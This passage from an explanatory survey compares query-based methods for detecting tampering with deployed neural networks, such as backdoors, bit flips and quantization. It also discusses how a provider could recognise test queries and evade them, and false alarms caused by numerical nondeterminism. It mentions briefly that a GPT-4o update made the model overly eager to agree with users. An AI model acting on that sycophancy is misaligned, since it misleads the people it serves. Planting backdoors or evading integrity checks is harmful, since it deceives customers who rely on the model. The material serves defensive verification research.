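*PublicCheck* also claims to cut the generation time per image from 300 seconds to one. The 300-second figure is for sensitive samples of faces. Making 100 candidates took 2,965 seconds and selecting the best ten took another 725, or 369 seconds for each image kept. The one-second figure is for *PublicCheck* at $\sigma = 0.50$, which requires nine queries. At the setting that requires only five, a face takes about nine seconds, still around 40 times faster than a sensitive sample. Neither *PublicCheck* time includes training the autoencoder, which takes hours for large images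 but only has to be done once.

### Whether old pairs help an attacker

Because pairs must vary unpredictably, Wang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker had collected up to 2,000 verification images per class. They compressed a model and trained it to keep the recorded labels on those images. After training on 1,000 sensitive samples per class, the compressed model gave the expected labels on more than 80% of new sensitive samples. After training on *PublicCheck* images, it gave the expected labels on fewer than 2% of new ones.

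He and colleagues found the opposite for their own method. In their test, an attacker generated sensitive samples from the original model and used them to retrain a poisoned traffic-sign model. The retraining made the tampering easier to detect, and the chance of missing it with a single new image fell from 12.3% to 4.8%. They argue that the extra training moved the model even further from the original.

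The two experiments used different alterations, so both results could be right. The cautious choice is not to reuse a sensitive sample once the provider has seen it, even if this means generating more samples.

### Inputs near a boundary

PublicCheck, like most other designs, uses inputs near the decision boundary, where labels change. The sensitivity measure $S$ is instead used to find inputs whose outputs change when the model does. Le Merrer and Trédan's *TamperNN* (2019) finds inputs that are likely to change class if somebody attacks the model. They tested it on trojans, quantization, fine-tuning, compression and added watermarks. The check needs only labels, but their stored inputs missed the lightest compression.

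The sample pairs of Gao, Tang and colleagues, described earlier, have one input on each side of the same boundary. They did only slightly better than random pairs against 8-bit weights, so much of the benefit may come from sending two inputs.

An input can also be close to several boundaries at once. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking* tries to make the classifier equally unsure about all its classes. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and there are $C$ classes, it minimises the variance

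$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(p_c - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2.$$

The variance is zero when every class has the same probability, which is 10% each with ten classes. The generator that Yin and colleagues trained in 2022 had a similar term in its loss, but this method adjusts existing images in small steps instead of producing new ones. The method needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. The paper reports that its samples could detect a change of only about 0.0001 spread across a model's weights.

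### Where several classes meet

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, let the company choose how many classes should meet at the test input. Their method, IBSF, takes the $K$ classes that the model ranks highest for an ordinary image and changes the pixels slightly to maximise the partial entropy

$$H_K(x) = -\sum_{i \in C_K} p_i \log p_i,$$

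where $C_K$ is the set of those $K$ classes. As with sensitive samples, the change to the image has to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$.

For $K$ of three or more, the maximum occurs when each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$ and the others have none. For $K = 2$, the maximum is not the intended 50/50 split, because each term $-p \log p$ is largest at $p = 1/e$, or 36.8%. The two classes therefore get 36.8% each, and the remaining 26.4% goes to classes outside the set. The input can still be on the boundary between the two classes.

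Bai and colleagues offer a proof that inputs are more sensitive where more classes meet. They define sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after a modification, and assume that the modification leaves each probability the same on average. If $p_i$ changes by $\Delta p_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_i (p_i + \Delta p_i) \log p_i\right] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

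The right-hand side is the ordinary entropy, which equals $\log K$ when $K$ classes tie, so it grows with $K$.

This definition gives the same value even when nobody has changed the model and every $\Delta p_i$ is zero, so it measures how unsure the original model is rather than how much its answers change. The proof doesn't establish that labels flip more often.

A simpler argument supports the same design. Suppose $K$ classes are almost exactly tied, and a modification shifts their scores independently by random amounts of similar size. Each class is then equally likely to come out on top, so the original winner keeps its place with probability $1/K$. The label flips with probability

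$$1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Real modifications don't shift every class equally, and the search doesn't produce perfect ties, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

Bai and colleagues tested six kinds of modification and made ten altered models for each, which gives a better idea of how results vary than testing one altered model per attack. One of the hardest to detect was a targeted attack, which retrains the model to misclassify one particular image while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, a single input detected this attack 35.7% of the time with $K = 2$ and 65.2% of the time with $K = 10$, more than twice the rate they measured for *PublicCheck*.

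Five inputs detected every kind of modification in every test, provided $K$ was large enough. With $K = 2$, one input did slightly worse than one sensitive sample against trojans, by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on traffic signs. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the trojan attack's large changes to the last layer, which sensitive samples are designed to cover.

Making $K$ as large as possible makes the inputs easier to anticipate, because the search has fewer boundaries to choose from. A ten-class model has only one possible set of ten classes, but 210 possible sets of six.

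The team tested this risk by giving an attacker 1,000 inputs with their labels. Retraining reduced the detection rate on those inputs to zero but lowered the rate on new inputs by only about 10%. This further supports using each input once.

IBSF also makes inputs quickly. For a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet, Bai and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds per input, compared with 17 for *PublicCheck* and 141 for sensitive samples. On small CIFAR-10 images, all three methods took less than four seconds. The speed difference matters most for a server that has to make new pairs for many customers.

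Their method requires the original weights. They don't consider this a real disadvantage, because the owner can generate the inputs and give them to a trusted server. They also warn that anyone who makes a key by querying a live service can't be sure the service was intact at the time. This timing problem, described at the start, doesn't apply when the developer supplies the model directly to the server, as in *PublicCheck*.

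The teams disagree about which images look natural. Wang and colleagues found that only 1% of sensitive samples passed their similarity filter. Bai and colleagues found that images from *PublicCheck* had more noticeable flaws, such as a wolf with a distorted eye, than those from IBSF, whose small pixel changes were almost invisible. A realistic wolf can pass a filter that compares it with other images of its class, even if it differs visibly from the original photograph. But the provider never sees the original, so the image only has to avoid standing out from other queries.

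### Steep boundaries

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, a paper from the CVPR conference, also look for inputs where several classes meet, but prefer places where the boundary is steep. They work with the raw scores that the model computes before converting them into probabilities. As Hoque and colleagues summarise the objective, the search minimises

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_K) - \lambda \|y_K\|_2,$$

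where $y_K$ contains the $K$ highest scores and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the scores equal, and the second makes them large.

Inputs with the same class probabilities can differ in how sensitive they are to an edit. Three classes with scores of (2, 2, 2) have equal probabilities, and so do three with scores of (20, 20, 20), but an edit that changes one class's score by 1% shifts it by 0.02 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. With larger scores, the same edit can therefore flip the label even when the top scores are further apart. The same happened with the two-input classifier, where changing the first weight by only 0.1% changed the label of (10.01, 10.00), while (1.01, 1.00) needed a change of about 1%.

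The method also spreads its inputs over different parts of the boundary, which *SDBF* calls a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy. This serves a similar purpose to He and colleagues' coverage of neurons. In its abstract, *SDBF* claims better sensitivity and efficiency than earlier methods that use only labels.

Not every model has steep boundaries. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, tends to smooth them, so the team also tested the method on two CIFAR-10 models trained that way. According to the *SDBF* supplement, bit flips left the ImageNet model unable to classify anything properly, and increasing $K$ no longer had a consistent effect for either *SDBF* or IBSF. A company would notice damage this severe anyway by testing the model on a few ordinary photographs.

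### Learning from altered models

MiSentry, which Chaoxiang He, Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't aim for boundaries at all. The owner makes a collection of altered models and looks for inputs on which they disagree with the original. If $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_m$ are the weights of the altered models and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions, the basic objective is

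$$\max_x \sum_{j=1}^{m} D\left(f_\theta(x), f_{\theta_j}(x)\right).$$

Testing inputs on a collection of changed models is closer to what the company wants to know than the first-order expansion is, because the expansion assumes small changes in random directions, while the collection can include a real backdoor or a fine-tuned model. However, the inputs may work only on the kinds of changes in the collection. To address this, MiSentry uses meta-learning, a family of techniques that help a program apply what it learns from some cases to new ones.

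Wang and colleagues had tried a smaller version of this idea. In one variant of *PublicCheck*, the server trains a substitute for the original model, attacks a copy of the substitute, and searches for images on which the two disagree. With a single query, this raised the backdoor detection rate by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on handwritten digits. With five queries, both variants detected every backdoor, so the team considered the extra work unnecessary.

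Hoque and colleagues also describe a constraint in MiSentry that keeps the original model's uncertainty about each input, measured by entropy, within the range found for ordinary inputs. IBSF instead makes the entropy as high as possible. MiSentry therefore excludes many of the most unstable inputs, but the ones it uses resemble normal traffic more closely.

### Comparing the requirements

All these methods can check a deployed model using only its top-1 labels. They differ in what they need from the original model to make the key.

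| Method | What the search looks for | What it needs to make the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | Outputs that change fastest with the weights | Weights |
| PublicCheck | Images on either side of a boundary | Probabilities, or labels with a simpler search; a trained autoencoder |
| Variance-based samples | Equal probabilities for all classes | Probabilities |
| IBSF | A point where $K$ classes meet | Weights |
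| SDBF | A point where $K$ classes have equal, large scores | Weights |
| MiSentry | Disagreement with altered models | Weights and a collection of altered models |

The company in the traffic-sign example has the weights, so it can use any of these methods. A broker who receives the model as a locked program can't compute gradients and would have to use *PublicCheck* or the variance-based method. If the program returns only labels, the only option left is *PublicCheck* with the simpler search.

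The published detection rates are hard to compare because the teams tested different changes under the same names. He and colleagues used "compression" to mean converting the weights to 8 bits, while Wang and colleagues used it to mean removing up to 24% of the weights. Both teams tested backdoors, but neither tested the targeted attack that changes the model's answer for one image. When Bai and colleagues tested sensitive samples and *PublicCheck* on that attack, five queries were sometimes too few for either method to detect it, although both had detection rates at or near 100% with five queries in their original papers.

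## An independent comparison of five methods

Hoque and colleagues at the University of Tennessee tested SDBF, IBSF, PublicCheck, MiSentry and sensitive samples on the same altered models. Their main measure is the flip rate, which equals the detection rate when only one input is sent. It therefore compares how sensitive each method's individual inputs are, without the extra detection gained by sending several.

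### The altered models

The team used three networks: ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier; MobileNetV3, a small network designed for phones; and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. They combined each network with CIFAR-100, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, which gave nine original models. For each of these they made 30 altered versions, five of each kind:

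- Last-layer fine-tuning stopped as soon as it changed the label of a probe image, or after 5,000 steps.
- The targeted attack adjusted the weights for two classes so that the model misclassified one chosen image, while trying to preserve its other answers.
- The backdoor attack retrained the whole network but could cost at most three percentage points of accuracy.
- The bit-flip attack changed at most five bits and favoured those that altered the fewest labels.
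- Quantization stored the weights at 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits.
- Pruning removed the smallest 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights.

For each original model, Hoque and colleagues took 500 inputs from each method and 500 ordinary inputs, and compared their labels before and after each change. That makes 135,000 comparisons per method, but they all involve the same 270 altered models, so the results depend a good deal on which changes the team chose.

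### How often the labels changed

The table gives the flip rates averaged over all nine original models and all six kinds of change. The last column applies the formula for independent pairs to each flip rate and is not a result of the study.

| Inputs | Flip rate | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one changed label |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 5 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 5 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 9 |
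| MiSentry | 20.8% | 13 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 22 |
| Ordinary inputs | 7.1% | 41 |

All five methods did better than ordinary inputs. The results support Bai and colleagues' claim that SDBF is more sensitive than earlier methods, although its lead over IBSF is less than four points.

The query counts are too optimistic for subtle changes, because a few drastic changes raise the averages. The flip rates for each kind of change differ enormously:

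| Change | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Sensitive samples | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 21.36% | 15.47% | 2.46% | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.24% |
| Targeted attack | 18.95% | 13.19% | 5.61% | 4.48% | 18.88% | 0.86% |
| Backdoor | 79.42% | 76.25% | 49.76% | 38.71% | 30.61% | 6.44% |
| Bit flips | 48.01% | 47.24% | 25.74% | 10.02% | 0.03% | 2.33% |
| Quantization | 66.39% | 61.04% | 51.72% | 43.02% | 18.76% | 21.09% |
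| Pruning | 62.04% | 61.39% | 40.84% | 28.06% | 9.68% | 11.61% |

If the provider has fine-tuned only the last layer, a company needs 121 PublicCheck images for a 95% chance of seeing a changed label, rather than the nine calculated from the average. Nine images would give it a chance of about 20%. With SDBF it would need 13 images instead of five, and with MiSentry 598 instead of 13. These figures are also averages over 45 altered models for each kind of change, so the hardest individual cases need more.

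The labels of sensitive samples changed less often than those of ordinary inputs after fine-tuning, bit flips, quantization and pruning, four of the six kinds of change. Their advantage in the overall average comes entirely from backdoors and targeted attacks. The fine-tuning result is especially surprising because the method looks for inputs whose outputs respond to the last layer's weights. A likely reason is that, as described earlier, the search doesn't account for how close the label is to changing.

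### Why the original papers report higher rates

Wang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 59.0% for a single PublicCheck image at the default setting, about twice the rate in the new comparison. Much of the gap arises because the two studies tested different changes to the model. The 59.0% is an average over backdoor attacks, for which Hoque and colleagues found a rate of 49.8%. Their overall average is lower because it also includes fine-tuning and targeted attacks, which the original experiments didn't include.

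Hoque and colleagues don't explain the remaining differences, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Larger networks probably don't explain PublicCheck's lower detection rates in the new comparison. Wang and colleagues found that detection improved as networks grew and as the number of classes rose. With one image, PublicCheck detected a backdoor in more than 88% of trials on CIFAR-100, compared with 76% on CIFAR-10. If that pattern held, the new comparison should have produced higher rates than the original.

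The implementation is a more likely cause. Hoque and colleagues adapted PublicCheck's released code, and their average of 29.4% is close to the 30.3% that Wang and colleagues measured at their widest noise scale. The adapted version may place its images farther from the decision boundary than the original at its default setting. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because the two averages cover different changes.

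For IBSF, the gap is even larger, although the team used the official code. Bai and colleagues detected a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with one input 65.2% of the time when ten classes met at that input. The rate in the new comparison was 13.2%. The number of classes may explain much of this. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an input where ten classes meet always involves the two that the attacker altered. Ten classes chosen at random would include at least one of the two altered classes about 19% of the time on CIFAR-100, 42% on GTSRB and 2% on ImageNet, an average of 21%. Real selections aren't random, but the calculation shows why an attack on two classes is much harder to detect in a model with a thousand classes.

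The experiments also used different networks and different versions of the attack. Bai and colleagues tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network on traffic signs and a 121-layer network on ImageNet. Hoque and colleagues limited how much the four pixel-editing methods could change an image. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the limit is a typical change of about three brightness levels out of 255. A tight limit could stop some inputs from reaching the intended boundary. PublicCheck had no such limit, which slightly favours it in the comparison.

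The low rate for sensitive samples needs the most caution. He and colleagues reported detecting more than 99.95% of attacks, but they used a selected set of images instead of a single one. In the new comparison, quantization changed the predicted label for 21.1% of ordinary inputs but only 18.8% of sensitive samples. Mild changes to the model can't explain that result, because they should have changed few labels for ordinary inputs as well.

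The adapted search may be weaker than the original. He and colleagues add up the squared gradients of all the model's outputs, whereas the adapted version maximises the gradient of a single statistic that combines several classes, so the classes' gradients can partly cancel. The 13.0% therefore fairly measures the version that Hoque and colleagues tested, but perhaps not the method that He and colleagues published. The results for SDBF and MiSentry are similarly uncertain, because Hoque and colleagues wrote their own implementations of both.

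### Sensitivity makes inputs easier to tell apart

The inputs that flip most often also differ most from ordinary ones. Hoque and colleagues prove a theorem about how large this difference must be. Let $P_F$ be the distribution of a method's chosen inputs, $P_G$ the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $s_T(x)$, as before, the probability that a modification from the collection $T$ flips the label of input $x$. The margin between the two average flip rates is

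$$D = \bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_G,$$

where $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_G$ are the averages of $s_T(x)$ over $P_F$ and $P_G$.

The theorem states that the best possible way of telling the two groups apart has a balanced accuracy of at least

$$\frac{1 + |D|}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of chosen inputs identified as chosen and the share of ordinary inputs identified as ordinary. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the chosen inputs are.

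The proof is short. If a classifier calls every input in some set $A$ "chosen" and every other input "ordinary", its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{P_F(A) + 1 - P_G(A)}{2}.$$

The best classifier uses the set $A$ for which $P_F(A) - P_G(A)$ is largest. This largest difference is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, so the best balanced accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. By a standard result, the averages of any quantity between 0 and 1 under the two distributions differ by at most TV. A flip probability is such a quantity, so TV is at least $|D|$.

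For PublicCheck, $D$ is $0.294 - 0.071$, or 0.223 before rounding the two rates, and the bound is

$$\frac{1 + 0.223}{2} = 61.1\%.$$

The bounds for the other methods are 71.1% for SDBF, 69.3% for IBSF, 56.9% for MiSentry and 52.9% for sensitive samples. The theorem holds for any collection of changes, so the collection with the largest margin gives the strongest bound. Counting only backdoors raises PublicCheck's margin to 0.433 and its bound to 71.7%.

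These are minimum values, and a small margin doesn't guarantee concealment. Sensitive samples had the smallest margin but were among the easiest inputs to tell apart. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to traces that the search leaves in the inputs and that have little to do with sensitivity.

Their experiments indicate that a provider able to recognise test queries can remove the advantage of sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues concluded otherwise from their tests of PublicCheck, in which a classifier trained to separate PublicCheck images from ordinary ones did no better than guessing. But they also reported that single PublicCheck images flipped 59.0% of the time, while randomly selected inputs detected the same attacks in at most about 20% of trials. The margin is therefore at least 0.39, so by the theorem some classifier must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 69.5%, even though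 the one they trained did not.

### The price of looking ordinary

Since a wide margin makes inputs easy to tell apart, well-hidden inputs can't flip much more often than ordinary ones. But if a company accepts that its inputs can be told apart with a balanced accuracy of 55%, the theorem allows a margin of up to 0.10 and a flip rate of about 17%. At that rate, the company would need 16 queries for a 95% chance of a changed label, compared with 41 for ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out such inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them.

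Hoque and colleagues looked for a compromise in two ways. First, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they tightened MiSentry's limit on the original model's uncertainty. When the limit allowed the full range found among ordinary inputs, 26.8% of the labels flipped and they could identify 95.0% of the test inputs. When it allowed only the middle fifth of that range, the flip rate fell to 17.6%, but they could still identify 72.4% of the test inputs.

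They then designed a method called MAZE, which also searches for inputs on which the original model and a set of altered ones disagree. MAZE requires the network's internal response to each input to stay close to its responses to ordinary inputs, and it rejects inputs whose top two classes have scores that are too close. Under these constraints, the search often failed and returned 26.2% of the inputs unchanged. The others were harder to identify than those of the five existing methods, but they flipped only 7.19% of the time, barely more than the 7.10% for ordinary inputs. By the same calculation as before, a company would need 41 inputs of either kind.

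MAZE may have achieved slightly more than this comparison suggests. It excludes inputs whose margin between classes is as small as in the lowest tenth of ordinary inputs, and these are the most likely to flip. Ordinary inputs that passed the same test would probably flip less than 7.10% of the time, so the search may have made up for some of the loss caused by this exclusion. Still, a company could have skipped the search and used unselected photographs with almost the same result.

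### Using more ordinary inputs

Hoque and colleagues limit their conclusions to the methods, networks, image collections and changes they tested, along with close variants, and don't claim that every query-based check is insecure. PublicCheck kept its advantage in the setting where they were least able to recognise test inputs. It took 66 queries to collect ten changed labels with 95% probability, compared with 221 for ordinary inputs. A company that trusts its provider not to look for test queries can still benefit from a more sensitive key.

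A company that doesn't has good reason to use ordinary inputs. If they come from the same distribution as the rest of the traffic, there is no difference to recognise, and $D$ is zero. They take no time to generate, and anyone who can query the reference model can record their labels. The company in the traffic-sign example could even use its customers' photographs. It would run a sample through its own copy of the model and compare the labels with those the service had already returned, so the check would need no extra queries.

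The number of photographs needed depends on what the company wants to detect. At the study's average flip rates, a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label takes 13 ordinary photographs for quantization, 25 for pruning, 347 for a targeted attack and 1,247 for last-layer fine-tuning. A busy service handles that many quickly. The study's backdoors flipped 6.4% of the labels on ordinary photographs because the retraining also disturbed other answers. An attacker who avoided that side effect would be much harder to catch if the backdoor's trigger almost never appeared in real traffic.

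## Label changes in models nobody altered

All the detection rates given so far are based on treating a changed label as evidence of a changed model. In the 2018 paper on sensitive samples, He and colleagues argue that this is safe because neural network inference is deterministic, and "therefore no false positive is raised". They call this a guarantee and count it as an advantage over earlier methods.

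They ran their experiments on one server, with one graphics processor (GPU) and one version of TensorFlow. A real customer would record the labels on its own machine and compare them with answers from the provider's machine. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, distinguish determinism from consistency. Inference is deterministic if a given model and input always produce the same output on a given machine, and consistent if they produce the same output on every machine. The customer needs consistency, but the 2018 argument relies only on determinism.

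### How the order of additions can change a label

Most models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The processor rounds the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which it adds the terms.

Suppose two processors each keep three significant digits, and the traffic-sign model's score for "stop" is 7.04 + 4.03 − 5.00. The first processor works from left to right. It gets 11.07, rounds it to 11.1, and subtracts 5.00 to get 6.10. The second starts with the last two terms and gets 4.03 − 5.00 = −0.97, then 7.04 − 0.97 = 6.07. If the score for "yield" is 6.08, the model outputs "stop" on the first processor and "yield" on the second, with the same weights. If the score for "yield" is 4.00, it outputs "stop" on both.

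If the top two scores differ by $m$, and a new order of additions shifts that difference by $d$, the label can flip only if $|d| \geq m$. In the common 32-bit format, numbers have about seven significant digits, so $d$ is tiny and almost every photograph keeps its label. But an input at a decision boundary has an $m$ close to zero. The searches described earlier choose such inputs because small changes to the weights flip their labels, but rounding can flip them too.

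In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, a classifier given a picture of a shirt assigned "shirt" a probability of 0.98742348 on an Intel processor and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. For a picture that the team had adjusted to lie at a boundary between labels, the Intel machine returned "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, and the AMD machine returned "coat" with 0.49999996.

### Differences between machines

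Processors differ in how many numbers they can add at once, so they group the terms of a long sum differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added 10,000 equal terms, whose exact sum is 1, on two Nvidia GPUs. An A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. They conclude that a trained model is in practice a family of very similar functions, one for each type of hardware. A label mismatch therefore proves that two functions differ, but their weights may be the same.

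The mathematical library matters too. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, found small differences between libraries such as Intel's MKL, Nvidia's CUDA and Apple's Accelerate. A new version of the same software doesn't always change the results. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, got equivalent results from several versions of TensorFlow.

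The 2021 paper compared the outputs of three image classifiers on nine machines and found at least four different sets of probabilities for each classifier. To test whether labels could differ too, the team made 100 inputs per classifier, moving each one toward a decision boundary until its top two probabilities were almost equal. The label differed between machines for 48% of the handwritten digit inputs, 12% of the clothing inputs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 inputs.

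A follow-up, *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), used such inputs to identify the processor behind a service. A model's owner could use them to check that a customer runs it only on licensed hardware. The team rented four types of processor from Google and installed identical software on each. Starting from 400 test images of clothing and 400 from CIFAR-10, a program searched for images that one type of processor would label differently from the other three. It succeeded for 70.5% of the clothing images and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 images. Inference was deterministic on each type of processor but not consistent across types.

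These rates come from deliberate searches for disagreement, so they overstate the risk for an ordinary key. Saving the images in a normal file format would also remove many of these inputs, because it rounds pixels to whole brightness levels. In the least distorted sets, the search had typically changed pixels by less than a tenth of one level out of 255, and rounding would erase most of that change. A rounded image could still be next to a decision boundary, but only by chance.

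The 2023 study was much larger, with 64 CPU setups and 11 GPUs. A single model and input produced up to 26 different sets of probabilities across the 75 machines. Each CPU setup always gave the same results when rerun, but 39 of the 99 outputs from GPUs weren't repeatable even on the same GPU. Before its first calculation, the software times several methods of computing each layer, once each, and picks the fastest, so other activity on the machine can change which method it picks. In 33 runs of one model on one image, a P100 GPU used six different sequences of methods and produced four different outputs.

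These results contradict the 2018 premise, because He and colleagues also used a GPU. But the results are consistent with their seeing no false alarms, since Schlögl and colleagues report that labels rarely flip on natural inputs. A further advantage of using ordinary photographs as a key is that few of them lie close enough to a boundary for rounding to change their labels.

### Why a busy server gives different answers

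Language models have made the problem much easier to see. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With random sampling switched off, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so each token is like a top-1 label. If one token changes, everything after it can change too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When there are few requests, the GPU may split each sum among several cores and then add up the partial results, whereas with many requests each core can compute whole sums. The order of additions for the same question can therefore change with the server's load. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU with the same batch gave identical results.

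According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. After three types of operation were replaced with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Batching also affects image classifiers, so Möller and colleagues processed one image at a time in their hardware experiments. Rounding errors are far larger in the many language models that use 16-bit numbers. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, compared with 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how rounding differences can help an outsider work out which software and hardware a service uses.

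Software faults, as well as rounding, can make unaltered weights give new answers. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in software that runs language models and attributed about 19% purely to numerical precision. Most of the others came from faults in the software. A mismatch caused by such a fault is a false alarm about the weights, but the customer would still want to know about the fault.

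### Thresholds, margins and fixed machines

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore a single mismatch. Suppose the company sends 20 pairs, and rounding flips each label with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. This figure is only an illustration and is probably far too high for ordinary photographs. If the company reports a change after $k$ or more mismatches, its false alarm rate is

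$$\sum_{j=k}^{20} \binom{20}{j} (0.01)^j (0.99)^{20-j}.$$

The table compares this rate with the chance of detecting two real changes, one that flips 30% of labels and one that flips 5%.

| Mismatches required | False alarm rate | Detection, 30% flipped | Detection, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 99.9% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 99.2% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 96.5% | 7.5% |

With one check a day, the strict rule would cause about 66 false alarms a year. Requiring three mismatches would cause about one every three years. The three-mismatch rule would detect the larger change almost as often, but it would usually miss the smaller one. Sending more pairs would make the smaller change easier to detect, but it would also make rounding more likely to flip at least one label.

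The calculation works for random variation from one check to the next, such as changes in batch size, but not if the provider moves the model to a new type of processor. Any pair that flips because of the move will probably flip in every later check, so three such pairs would set off the alarm every day.

A safety margin reduces the number of such pairs. The company keeps an input only if the gap between the model's top two probabilities is larger than any change rounding could cause. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, for which numerical differences are harmless if the margin is large. In the examples from the 2021 forensic paper, changing machines shifted the gap by less than 0.000002, so a margin of 0.0001 would be ample.

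For 32-bit models, such a margin barely reduces sensitivity to changes. In the two-input classifier described earlier, the input (1.0001, 1.0000) has a score of 0.0001, and its label flips if the first weight falls by more than 0.01%. A 16-bit model might need a margin of 0.01. The closest suitable input would then be (1.01, 1.00), whose label flips only if the first weight falls by more than about 1%. Wide margins can remove most of the benefit of choosing inputs, as may have happened with MAZE.

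The company can also test its pairs on several types of processor before storing them and discard any whose label differs between processors. This takes little computing time, but it can't cover hardware that the provider hasn't bought yet.

A stricter solution is to fix the whole environment. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the model, software and device never change and the calculations are batch-invariant, a checker can rerun a query and require exactly the same numbers. But many services use several types of GPU and their own software. TensorFlow has a setting that stops it from choosing methods by speed, but two GPUs may still use different methods because they don't support the same ones.

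Batch-invariant calculation also makes a service slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced it as an option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), the server's output fell by 56% when one request that needed reproducible answers was added to a batch, because every request in the batch then had to use the slower calculations.

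Developers also have to keep results independent of the batch whenever they rewrite their kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Some now use AI agents to write faster ones. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published kernels written by such agents and confirmed that 19 gave results that depended on the batch. When they added a check for this to the agents' workflow, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the new kernels kept 91.8% of the original gain in speed.

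### When the name stays the same and the service changes

A fixed environment is harder to get from a service that the customer knows only by a model name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that such a name refers to a configuration of weights, standing instructions, safety filters, software and hardware. Routine maintenance can change any of these even if nobody substitutes a different model. The provider may also give users different configurations while it tests an update.

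They call a name stable over a set of circumstances $C$, such as a period of time or a group of users, if

$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $i$ is the name, $r(i; c)$ is the configuration it leads to in circumstances $c$, and $s$ is one fixed configuration. If the name isn't stable, a safety audit may be correct about the configuration it tested and still say nothing reliable about the one a customer uses later. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with its users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model had the same name throughout, so researchers couldn't tell whether their earlier findings still applied.

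Ristea and Mavroudis measured stability using a short code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. They received 223 different codes for GPT-4.1, and the most common came with only 7.2% of the answers. Two of those answers picked at random would therefore have the same code at most 7.2% of the time. Even the most stable of the dated names, which are supposed to refer to one fixed version, returned 37 codes.

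This doesn't mean GPT-4.1 had 223 sets of weights. OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the code covers, and a new code doesn't show that any answer changed. But a customer who records a key from a live service may get labels from several configurations in the same key. Ristea and Mavroudis say that any outside test has to avoid reporting this variation as a change of model. They consider attestation more dependable when the provider is willing to set it up. The company in the traffic-sign example avoids the problem by recording its key from its own copy.

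### Changes that the owner has approved

Sometimes the weights do change, but with permission. The company might retrain its model to recognise a new sign, fix a known weakness, or agree to 8-bit storage in return for a lower price. A mismatch then correctly indicates that the model has changed, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

Neither a digest nor a set of verification pairs can distinguish a harmless change from an attack, although a digest stays the same when only the hardware changes. Verification pairs show roughly how much the model's answers have changed, but a harmless edit can change more answers than an attack does. At the flip rates Hoque and colleagues measured for SDBF, a company that sent ten inputs would expect about seven mismatches from quantization it had approved and two from the targeted attack.

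The company therefore needs a record of the changes it has approved and a new key for each one. It has to send the new key to everyone who checks the model and withdraw the old one at the right moment, since using the old key too long causes false alarms.

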